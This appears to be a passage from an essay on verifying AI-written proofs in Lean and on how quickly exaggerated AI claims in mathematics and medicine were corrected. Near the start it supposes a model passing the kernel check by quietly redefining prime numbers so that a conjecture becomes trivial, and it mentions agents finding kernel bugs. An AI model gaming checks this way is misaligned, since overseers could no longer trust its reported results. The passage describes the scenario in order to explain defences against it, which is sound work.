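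A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof so that an author can work on something else first. A careful checker therefore asks Lean to list the assumptions behind the theorem. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three: that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that an element can be chosen from any non-empty collection, and that related objects can be treated as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number. If the proof still contains a `sorry`, an extra assumption appears on the list.

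### What an independent checker adds

A model could also pass the kernel's check by proving the wrong statement. Suppose it changed the definition of a prime number in its files so that a famous conjecture about primes became trivial. The kernel would accept the proof because each step would be valid under the new definition.

To rule this out, somebody writes a challenge file that relies only on Mathlib and contains only the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A separate program compares this file with the model's work to check that the model has proved the same statement, with the same underlying definitions, and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.

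Independent checkers also protect against mistakes in the kernel. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding such mistakes, and links to two accounts of kernel bugs from August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. A false proof would have to exploit a flaw in all of them, and different programs are unlikely to have the same flaw.

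Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's oversight, along with a proof that the kernel can't accept a false theorem. That guarantee depends on set theory being consistent, the compiler working, and Lean's official kernel having checked the proof correctly. Using Claude's checker on Claude's mathematics is also a little uncomfortable, so the kernels that other people wrote are still worth running. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

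### The Riemann hypothesis

When Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, he published 175,187 Lean files (about 17 million lines) and a four-page note, but no paper. According to Torres, written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading ten pages a day would need about 68 years to read them.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that the Riemann proof met all four of the resulting criteria:

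1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The files compile. Dozens of people compiled them without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The files prove that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's version, and both found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an exported copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected them.

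The Riemann hypothesis takes only two lines to state in Lean: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are known zeros that the hypothesis has never concerned.

The formal statement excludes 1 because of how Lean handles functions. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition produces one there that nobody chose. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the danger in an early version of the statement. If the value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Loeffler and Stoll, who describe the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), showed that the value is about −0.98, but the current version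 excludes 1 anyway.

Most of the checking was fast. The log kept by Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, shows that all the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. An independent kernel called nanoda then took 28 minutes to check the proof on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Lean's own kernels, which use one thread at a time, were still running on the exported proof when Sutherland updated the log that evening, although a module-by-module check with Lean's kernel had already passed. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so they stopped without a verdict, which is the right way for a checker to fail because it avoids a wrong one.

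Anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the comparison. Confirming that the proof was correct took about a day, whereas a drug trial usually takes years. For proofs in Lean, this removes the main objection to using models in mathematics, which is that long proofs are too hard to check.

### What remained to be understood

Two weeks after the release, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but were still working out why. After a very early look, Tao said the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory to other fields.

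Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began a guide for human readers. He wrote the 265-page draft with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and describes it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. Roughly, a zero in the wrong place would contribute more to the sum than the limit allows.

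However, the guide only reduces the question of whether the limit holds to thirteen hypotheses, and proves none of them outright. A reader can follow how the conclusion depends on the limit, but still has to rely on Lean for the hardest part. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation, dated 2 December, which also leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved.

The formal proof has become much shorter too. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a version with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that it proves the same theorems, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. It is still a long read, but a team of specialists could divide it up.

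Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why. The gap matters in practice because mathematicians can apply a method to other problems only if they understand it. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed an open online collaboration whose goals included a readable proof.

Official recognition takes even longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. The institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved in late November, according to the Chinese news report *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (科学网, 2026).

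### From prose to Lean in a day

The Riemann proof was released only in Lean, but OpenAI published its proof of the local smoothing conjecture in both forms. The conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models found a proof on 18 October. A Lean version followed on 19 October, and OpenAI released both a week later.

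Formalising the Kepler proof took Hales and his colleagues eleven years. Models have sped up formalisation so much that it can now take less time than a careful reading by experts. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, largely autonomously, with more than 13 million lines of Lean.

Taylor (2026) uses AI to verify his own papers in Lean, and his post *Lean for the working mathematician* gives instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model. Buzzard introduced the post by saying he would probably not have believed it in 2024.

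### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement means what it should. Buzzard gives an example on Xena that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A Lean statement about all natural numbers looks similar but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

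This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement, and the failure would lead someone to look for the cause. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose a translator also added the condition n ≤ 2 by accident. No number is both at least 3 and at most 2, so the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two.

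An expert can spot either mistake within a minute in a statement this short. Other statements need many definitions first. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove. That is good evidence, but weaker than the years of vetting behind Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

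A correct formal statement may also cover less than the paper it comes with. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems from October that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38 whose code doesn't even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the file proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper had Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

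Approving a formal statement therefore resembles screening a drug in that a specialist judges whether something short is right, and may be wrong. But if the mathematician has read the statement correctly, the theorem is true, whereas an oncologist who has read a proposal correctly still doesn't know whether the drug works.

### When the prose and the Lean disagree

People who want to learn from a proof usually read the prose version, and a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the prose is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of this fact and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The incorrect factorisation gives −1 at x = 0, where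 the polynomial equals 1.

Astra's Lean translation used the right factorisation and was valid, but the original argument was still wrong. A user who saw only that the translation had compiled might have believed that Lean had verified the original argument.

The team found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, which the company announced in September 2026. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker result by a slightly different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that "the Lean code merely tells us that the theorem is correct", so the paper needs its own review. They don't claim that the paper's lemma is false.

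They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result is about methods that must work on every possible text, so a mathematician can still compare one paper with one Lean file. Models can help with this comparison. When the team asked Astra to look for discrepancies in the lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

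If the proof in the paper differs from the one Lean checked, a mathematician who reuses a lemma from the paper may be relying on something Lean never checked. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

A formal check also doesn't establish that a result is new or important, so somebody still has to search the literature and judge what the theorem adds. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI could "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison is imperfect because a game ends when somebody wins, while mathematicians often use a new theorem to decide what to study next.

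### The load on referees

Models can now write proofs much faster than mathematicians can read them. First Proof needed 30 experts to referee 39 short solutions. At that ratio, the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October would need about 555 experts, and many of those papers are probably harder to read. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean proof.

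Some reviewers now ask for a formal proof before they will read a paper. Fukui submitted a proof that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not look for a mistake, explaining that proofs of this claim almost always contain a subtle one and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. The reviewer suggested formalising the argument in Lean with the help of AI agents.

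Fukui had never used Lean, but spent the following months on it. Most of the sixty-page argument held up, but the last step needed a certain expression never to take a square value, which Fukui had not proved. The manuscript had shown only that the expression was not the square of a polynomial, which is a weaker claim. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, a square.

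This arrangement saved the referee a long search and showed the author exactly what was missing. The author reports this single case in an essay that argues for machine checking, but it shows how formal proof can shift the work of checking from volunteers to the person making the claim. A similar rule for companies would answer much of the Mathathon letter's complaint about unpaid verification. Experts would still have to spend time reading statements, searching the literature and explaining the result.

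### Critics and defenders

Mathematicians have also responded to AI collectively, in the Leiden Declaration and in statements by several other groups. The most hostile response to the Riemann proof, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), came out the day the proof was released. It accused AI companies of valuing technical validity over "accountability, clarity, accessibility, and understanding", and argued that no human could reasonably claim responsibility for the proof and no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct.

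The objection about certainty is weak, because dozens of people compiled the proof within a day and several independent programs accepted it. That is a far stricter test than most published theorems have faced. The objection about understanding is much stronger, as the thirteen unproved hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide show. The association also objects to companies controlling the machines that scientists depend on, which proof checkers can't settle.

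In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura suggests that mathematicians like Lean mainly because it lets them collaborate with people they have never met. If Lean's kernel checks every contribution, a mathematician can use a stranger's lemma without knowing the stranger's reputation.

Some of Lean's leading users nevertheless worry about how quickly AI is adding to it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics on a large scale and are generally optimistic about AI. But they are "deeply concerned" by calls to formalise mathematics as fast as possible, and think a poor effort would probably do lasting damage.

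Some evidence suggests that models build formal proofs differently from people. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, replayed the history of nine large human projects in Lean and asked three models to take the next step at each point. Between 59% and 92% of the models' changes were to definitions containing a `sorry`, compared with 19% of people's changes. The models also made larger edits and almost never deleted anything.

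The vague prompt explains part of the difference, because a model given a gap and told to continue will naturally fill the gap. The three models are also no longer the latest. But people often leave a `sorry` in place while they decide how to structure the whole argument, and they delete definitions that turn out badly. A library that only grows could be entirely correct and still be very hard to learn from or build on.

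The result of a computer check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, but people decide which proofs to check. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and could finish only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Similarly, Fukui argues that Lean would have accepted the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof from an unknown author, but dozens of people might not have compiled them by the next morning.

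## In which field have claims been more exaggerated, and how fast were they corrected?

If the case for drug therapy is right, announcements about AI-proposed treatments will be exaggerated less often than announcements about theorems, and the exaggerations will be corrected sooner. Here, a claim is exaggerated if it goes beyond the evidence available at the time. A company has not exaggerated just because its promising drug later fails in a trial, but a guess presented as a finding is an exaggeration even if it turns out to be right.

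Four facts make the cases comparable: what somebody claimed, what was true, who corrected the claim, and how long that took.

### Ten Erdős problems with published solutions

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 on Bloom's website of Erdős problems looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

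Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. Within a few days, Weil had deleted his post, and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck, who had posted something similar, had explained that the model found the solutions in the literature.

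Bloom could correct the claim so quickly because he only had to see that the model's answers were references to other people's papers. He had no proof to check, so the episode shows that mathematicians can quickly spot a false claim of novelty, but not how quickly they would spot a false proof.

Other people still made a similar mistake after the correction. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), a lecture on AI in mathematics, lists 13 of some 700 Erdős problems as "resolved" by AI among the highlights of 2026. The 13 come from the Google DeepMind study, and eight of them already had published solutions.

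### Correct theorems with missing credit

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved or made progress on ten open problems. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the company said in its first press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

Specialists disagreed about two of the results. One improves the best known limit on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very high dimension. The proof presented its key argument as original, but Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised it from a paper he had published with a collaborator in 2016. The other result shows that some groups (a type of algebraic structure) are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups can't approximate them in a certain way. Its main step combined ideas from papers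 published in 2016 and 2019.

The objections came within a week, and by 4 August OpenAI had changed its announcement to describe each problem only as "long-standing". A spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the results and planned small updates to the paper, in line with standard academic practice.

The theorems remained valid, and OpenAI had published a Lean proof of each. The exaggeration was about how stuck mathematicians had been, which Lean can't check. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper and blamed the company's publicity "machine" for the exaggeration.

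The criticism was slightly exaggerated too. The headline attributes the charge of misconduct to "experts", but in the article only Miller makes it. Fournier-Facio makes the milder request that OpenAI meet the same academic standards as everyone else.

OpenAI had been more careful in February, when it published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an internal model's attempts at the ten problems in the first batch. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct, and now considered one wrong that it had first thought correct. The announcement was roughly accurate about how well the model had done.

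### The dispute over 722 manuscripts

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It released the proofs two weeks later, and until then nobody outside the company could confirm or correct the number. The proofs largely supported the claim, so OpenAI had probably not exaggerated, given what it knew.

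The company had meanwhile asked several mathematicians to form an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group, AGMAI, instead. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid. The group publishes its recommendations, and the company remains responsible for each release.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error ruined an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to all three.

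Three withdrawals out of 722 is a minimum error rate of 0.4%, because it counts only the errors found in the first day, when hardly anyone had read the manuscripts. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems, the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. She found the paper on it "so horribly written" that she needed AI to read it, and she found many of its citations irrelevant, though the paper did come with a Lean proof.

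The Association for Human Mathematics, which later attacked the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians had not asked for the work, called the release a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao reposted the statement. Aaronson replied that anyone may solve open problems, even a company that people hate, though he also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. His argument is stronger, because nobody needs permission to prove a theorem, but it doesn't answer the separate complaint about unreadable papers.

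The day after the release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in a hurriedly written post, *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), that outsiders knew nothing about the design, training, procedure or failure rate of OpenAI's model. He was largely right about the first three. But the release did include statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, so outsiders could estimate how often it had failed.

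Calling the ten files that OpenAI published "reasoning traces" is a clearer case of overstatement. Leech and colleagues point out that the files are compressed summaries of the model's attempts, and OpenAI called them summaries in its own announcement.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company welcomed scrutiny, would fix errors promptly and would withdraw papers it couldn't repair. The company also promised better citations and exposition, and money for workshops on understanding the results. For its next release, on 26 October, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. That description is much more modest than "breakthrough", and fairer for a proof that nobody has yet fully understood. On 5 November, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) still blamed the company's lack of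 transparency for continuing problems.

### Watson for Oncology

The best-known exaggeration in medical AI is older than today's language models. IBM's Watson, a system that searched text to answer questions, won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In October 2013, IBM and MD Anderson, a large cancer centre in Texas, announced that Watson would be used in a mission to end cancer, starting with leukaemia. University auditors later found that the project had cost about $62 million. The centre had already put the project on hold when the audit became public in early 2017, and had never used the system in routine care.

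IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the system sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those to avoid. IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries as a way to bring the expertise of a leading cancer centre to patients elsewhere.

The evidence for IBM's Watson for Oncology consisted mostly of agreement with doctors. At a hospital in Bangalore, a panel's choice of treatment for 638 breast cancer patients matched the system's advice in 93% of cases. The standard for a match was generous, since it included any treatment the system either recommended or listed for consideration. Doctors at a Danish hospital reportedly agreed with the system only about a third of the time and stopped using it. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that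 the system suggested what doctors were going to do anyway, not that patients lived longer.

Journalists at the health news site STAT did most of the public correcting. In September 2017 they reported that Watson for Oncology fell far short of IBM's promises. In July 2018 they described internal documents in which specialists had found "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, the system suggested bevacizumab, which can cause serious bleeding, for a hypothetical lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely. Many of the cases that Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors had used to train the system were also hypothetical. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its health business.

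Watson's bevacizumab error is the kind that a specialist can reject in a minute, and users did reject the system's advice. STAT quoted a doctor at a Florida hospital telling IBM that his hospital couldn't use the product for most cases and had bought it partly for marketing. Quick checks by specialists may well have protected patients. But such checks correct public claims only if someone publishes the results. The specialists' complaints went to IBM, and the public claims lasted for years.

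### AI-designed drugs that companies dropped

In January 2020 Exscientia, a British company, and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon announced that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, would be the first AI-designed molecule to enter a human trial. They said the design work had taken less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years. About two years later Sumitomo dropped the drug because the phase I trial had not met its criteria.

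The companies mainly claimed to be faster, and the failure doesn't make that false. Roughly half of all drugs fail in phase I. If anyone exaggerated, it was the readers and reporters who took a faster design process as evidence of a better drug. Saving three years at the start is valuable, but it doesn't change a drug's chance of passing phase II.

BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib for COVID-19, and the drug lowered deaths. The company's eczema cream, BEN-2293, was safe in a phase IIa trial but did not reduce itching or inflammation more than a placebo. The company reported this in April 2023 and soon afterwards announced that it would cut about half its staff. A journalist could have used either result alone to tell a misleading story about AI.

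The claims for a third drug, REC-994, came closer to exaggeration. In September 2024 the American company Recursion reported that the drug had met the main goal of its trial, which was safety, in 62 patients with malformed blood vessels in the brain. The company also highlighted promising trends in brain scans at the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm the trends, and Recursion stopped development in May 2025. It was able to correct its claim in eight months, which is fast for medicine, because the trial was still running and patients were still having scans.

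### Promised cures and the trial record

Executives have made much larger promises about cancer, several of which Angelo collects. Google's president, Ruth Porat, predicted in October 2025 that AI would be the key to a cure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of a "compressed 21st century", in which AI greatly speeds up medical progress. Larry Ellison of Oracle said at the White House in January 2025 that AI could lead to a cancer vaccine devised in about 48 hours.

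Ellison's promise is the easiest to check because it includes a number. A computer can quickly choose the ingredients of a personal cancer vaccine by comparing the tumour's genes with the patient's own. Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine works this way and targets up to 34 mutations for each patient. But their trial of 157 patients began in 2019 and first showed fewer recurrences in December 2022. Designing the vaccine in two days instead of two months would hardly shorten the wait to see whether the cancer returns.

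Some AI-assisted drugs have succeeded in clinical trials. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. In a phase IIa trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Only 18 patients took that dose, and the trial was mainly designed to test safety. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists designed with simulations and machine learning, had succeeded in phase III. People disagree about whether to call it an AI drug, since much of the software relied on conventional physics.

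Neither drug cures cancer, and neither came from a language model. In IQVIA's comparison, AI-assisted drugs have so far done no better than others in phase II. That record neither supports nor refutes a promise of cures within a few years. Developing a drug takes a little under ten years on average, so at that pace one that entered preclinical testing on the day Ellison spoke would reach patients in late 2034.

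This makes promises of cures very hard to correct. Bloom could show within days that ten problems already had solutions, but nobody can show in 2026 that AI won't cure cancer by 2035. Amodei's forecast is even harder to test, because its timeframe begins only when sufficiently powerful AI exists. David Ricks of Eli Lilly thinks current language models are "not particularly good" at biology or chemistry problems, but his scepticism will also take years to test.

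### When the sceptics were wrong

People have also often underestimated AI in mathematics recently. In February 2026, Scientific American wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". Three months later, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. By the end of November, AI had also helped settle the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

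Experts inside the AI companies made similar mistakes. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), published on 21 May, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that his company's unreleased models might soon write ten-page proofs, but that a hundred pages was beyond them. In August, an internal version of Claude showed that the six-dimensional sphere has what geometers call a complex structure, in a paper of some 120 pages, according to He. In October, OpenAI released a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Luong was describing his own company's models at the time and may have been right about them, but his remark would have badly misled a mathematician who used it to plan the year.

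Benchmark results have followed a similar pattern. FrontierMath is a set of hard problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched in late 2024, when models solved about 2%. One person who helped to write later problems, He, recalls a feeling that the benchmark would stay difficult for years and that models would not exceed 5%. Within months they reached 10% to 25%. On Tier 4, a harder set from 2025, scores rose from almost zero in April 2025 to about 10% in October and 90% by the summer of 2026.

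He then overcorrects by concluding that AI can now solve the typical well-defined research problem, in any branch of mathematics, 90% of the time. But every Tier 4 problem has a single exact number as its answer, so a model can score without a proof. The same benchmark also has a set of 49 open problems. By autumn 2026, AI had solved five of them alone and another five with human help. This suggests a success rate of about 10% for AI on its own, much closer to the rates on other lists of open problems.

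Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, rejected the hype but still expected rapid progress. In February he said that parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result. In May he told Castelvecchi that he was still fairly unimpressed, but that the sceptics were wrong about AI's potential and he was puzzled that models weren't already making big discoveries. He judged existing results by the evidence and future ones by how much the models knew and how well they reasoned, and both judgements have held up well.

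### How long the corrections took

The table lists the claims above that have been corrected. It leaves out DSP-1181, because its makers claimed little more than they had shown, and the promised cures, because it is too early to correct them.

| Claim | What was true | Who corrected it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems (October 2025) | It found published solutions | Bloom | Days |
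| Ten problems had seen no progress for a decade (August 2026) | Recent papers contained key ideas for at least two | Specialists in those fields | Under a week |
| Three new proofs (October 2026) | A sign error broke the argument | OpenAI withdrew them | Under a day |
| Watson would help to end cancer (2013) | The centre shelved the system without using it in routine care | University auditors | Over three years |
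| Watson for Oncology offered leading specialists' expertise | Some advice was unsafe, and no trial had shown a benefit | Journalists | Several years |
| REC-994 showed promising trends (2024) | The trends did not last | Recursion | Eight months |

In these cases, mathematicians corrected claims within days, while corrections in medicine took months or years. The medical exaggerations were also larger, because a hospital that bought Watson for its expertise did not get what it paid for, whereas a theorem remains valid even if it borrows an idea without credit. These cases count against the prediction that AI-proposed treatments attract less hype because specialists screen them first.

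But this comparison makes mathematics look better than it should. Two of the three exaggerated claims in mathematics were about novelty, and an expert can refute such a claim with a single reference. A subtle error in a long prose proof could last for years, as one did in Voevodsky's paper. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October came without a complete Lean proof, so some may contain errors that will take much longer to find. Watson also doesn't represent current language models well. A claim about a model such as Co-Scientist would make a fairer medical comparison, and the disputes over its proposals have so far been mild and limited to how new they were.

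### Studies that count exaggerations

Well-known cases can't show how often a field exaggerates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one field makes 1,000 announcements and exaggerates 5% of them, and that critics catch every exaggeration. Another field makes 100 announcements and exaggerates 20%, but critics catch only half. The first field will have 50 known exaggerations and the second only 10, although the second exaggerates at four times the rate. Well-known cases can show how exaggeration happens and how long it lasts, but to measure the rate, somebody has to sample announcements without knowing in advance which were exaggerated.

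In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the health research behind them. They found exaggerated advice to readers in 40% of the releases and exaggerated claims about cause and effect in 33%. Among releases about animal studies, 36% overstated what the results meant for people. When a release did this, 86% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 10% when the release did not. Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists therefore began in the universities' press offices.

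Matthew Abola and Vinay Prasad found a similar habit in cancer news. They searched stories from a few days in 2015 for words such as "breakthrough" and "miracle" and found them applied to 36 drugs. Half of the drugs had not been approved for any use, and five had no results from patients.

In 2020, Myura Nagendran and colleagues reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with clinicians, mostly at reading medical images. In 61 of them, the abstract stated that the AI did at least as well as the clinicians. Only nine of the 81 were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the test before collecting the data, and only 31 mentioned a need for further prospective studies or trials. These systems weren't language models, and reading a scan is a different task from choosing a drug.

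None of these three studies covers mathematics, so they can't show which field exaggerates more often. But they cast doubt on the idea that expert review keeps medical announcements modest. Before publication, experts had reviewed most of the research behind the press releases Sumner studied, yet at least a third of the releases exaggerated it.

### Why the fields differ

The difficulty of checking a drug is an obvious reason for medicine's slow corrections, but other differences between the fields could also matter.

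People in both fields have financial reasons to exaggerate, but the reasons differ. One argument is that AI companies pursue mathematics because they want to sell verifiability, and mathematics is the cleanest test of whether a machine is correct. If so, a theorem serves as an advertisement for the model, and it is effective once people have read the headline. A drug company earns most of its money only if its drug works, so it eventually has to find out whether it does. But a small biotechnology company may need to raise money years before then, and IBM sold Watson without a trial showing that patients benefited. Commercial motives explain the exaggeration better than they explain why corrections took days in mathematics and years in drug therapy.

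Famous problems attract both exaggerated claims and people who check them, but public attention speeds up a correction only if the public has something to examine. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day because they wanted to know whether it was right. The October 2025 mistake was possible because the ten Erdős problems were obscure enough for their solutions to go unnoticed. Cancer is at least as famous as any conjecture, yet the claims about Watson were not corrected quickly.

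Regulation restrains some medical claims. In the United States, a company may not advertise a drug for a use that the FDA hasn't approved, and mathematics has no equivalent rule. But the rule applies mainly to drugs on the market. It didn't restrain IBM's claims about Watson for Oncology, which the company sold as decision support without FDA approval, and it doesn't cover an executive's prediction about cures. Nearly all the exaggerated medical claims described here were about software, early research or the future, where regulation is weakest, so regulation seems to work where it applies.

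After ease of checking, the visibility of failures probably explains the most about how fast claims were corrected, because it also fits the differences within each field. In mathematics, outsiders quickly corrected the claims about Erdős problems and sphere packing because the evidence was public. They couldn't check OpenAI's claim of 100 solved problems until the company released the proofs, and they still can't examine most of the prompts. In medicine, the evidence against Watson stayed in internal documents for years, while the evidence against hydroxychloroquine came from a large public trial that reported about three months after the FDA's emergency authorisation.

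Failures are easier to track in medicine than in mathematics. American law requires the sponsors of most drug trials after phase I to register them publicly and report the results, so a failed trial usually leaves a public record whether or not the company wants one. No such rule covers attempts to prove a conjecture. OpenAI voluntarily stated that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, but it published that figure along with the successes. A list published beforehand, like the 68 conjectures that Bloom chose, would let outsiders count the failures.
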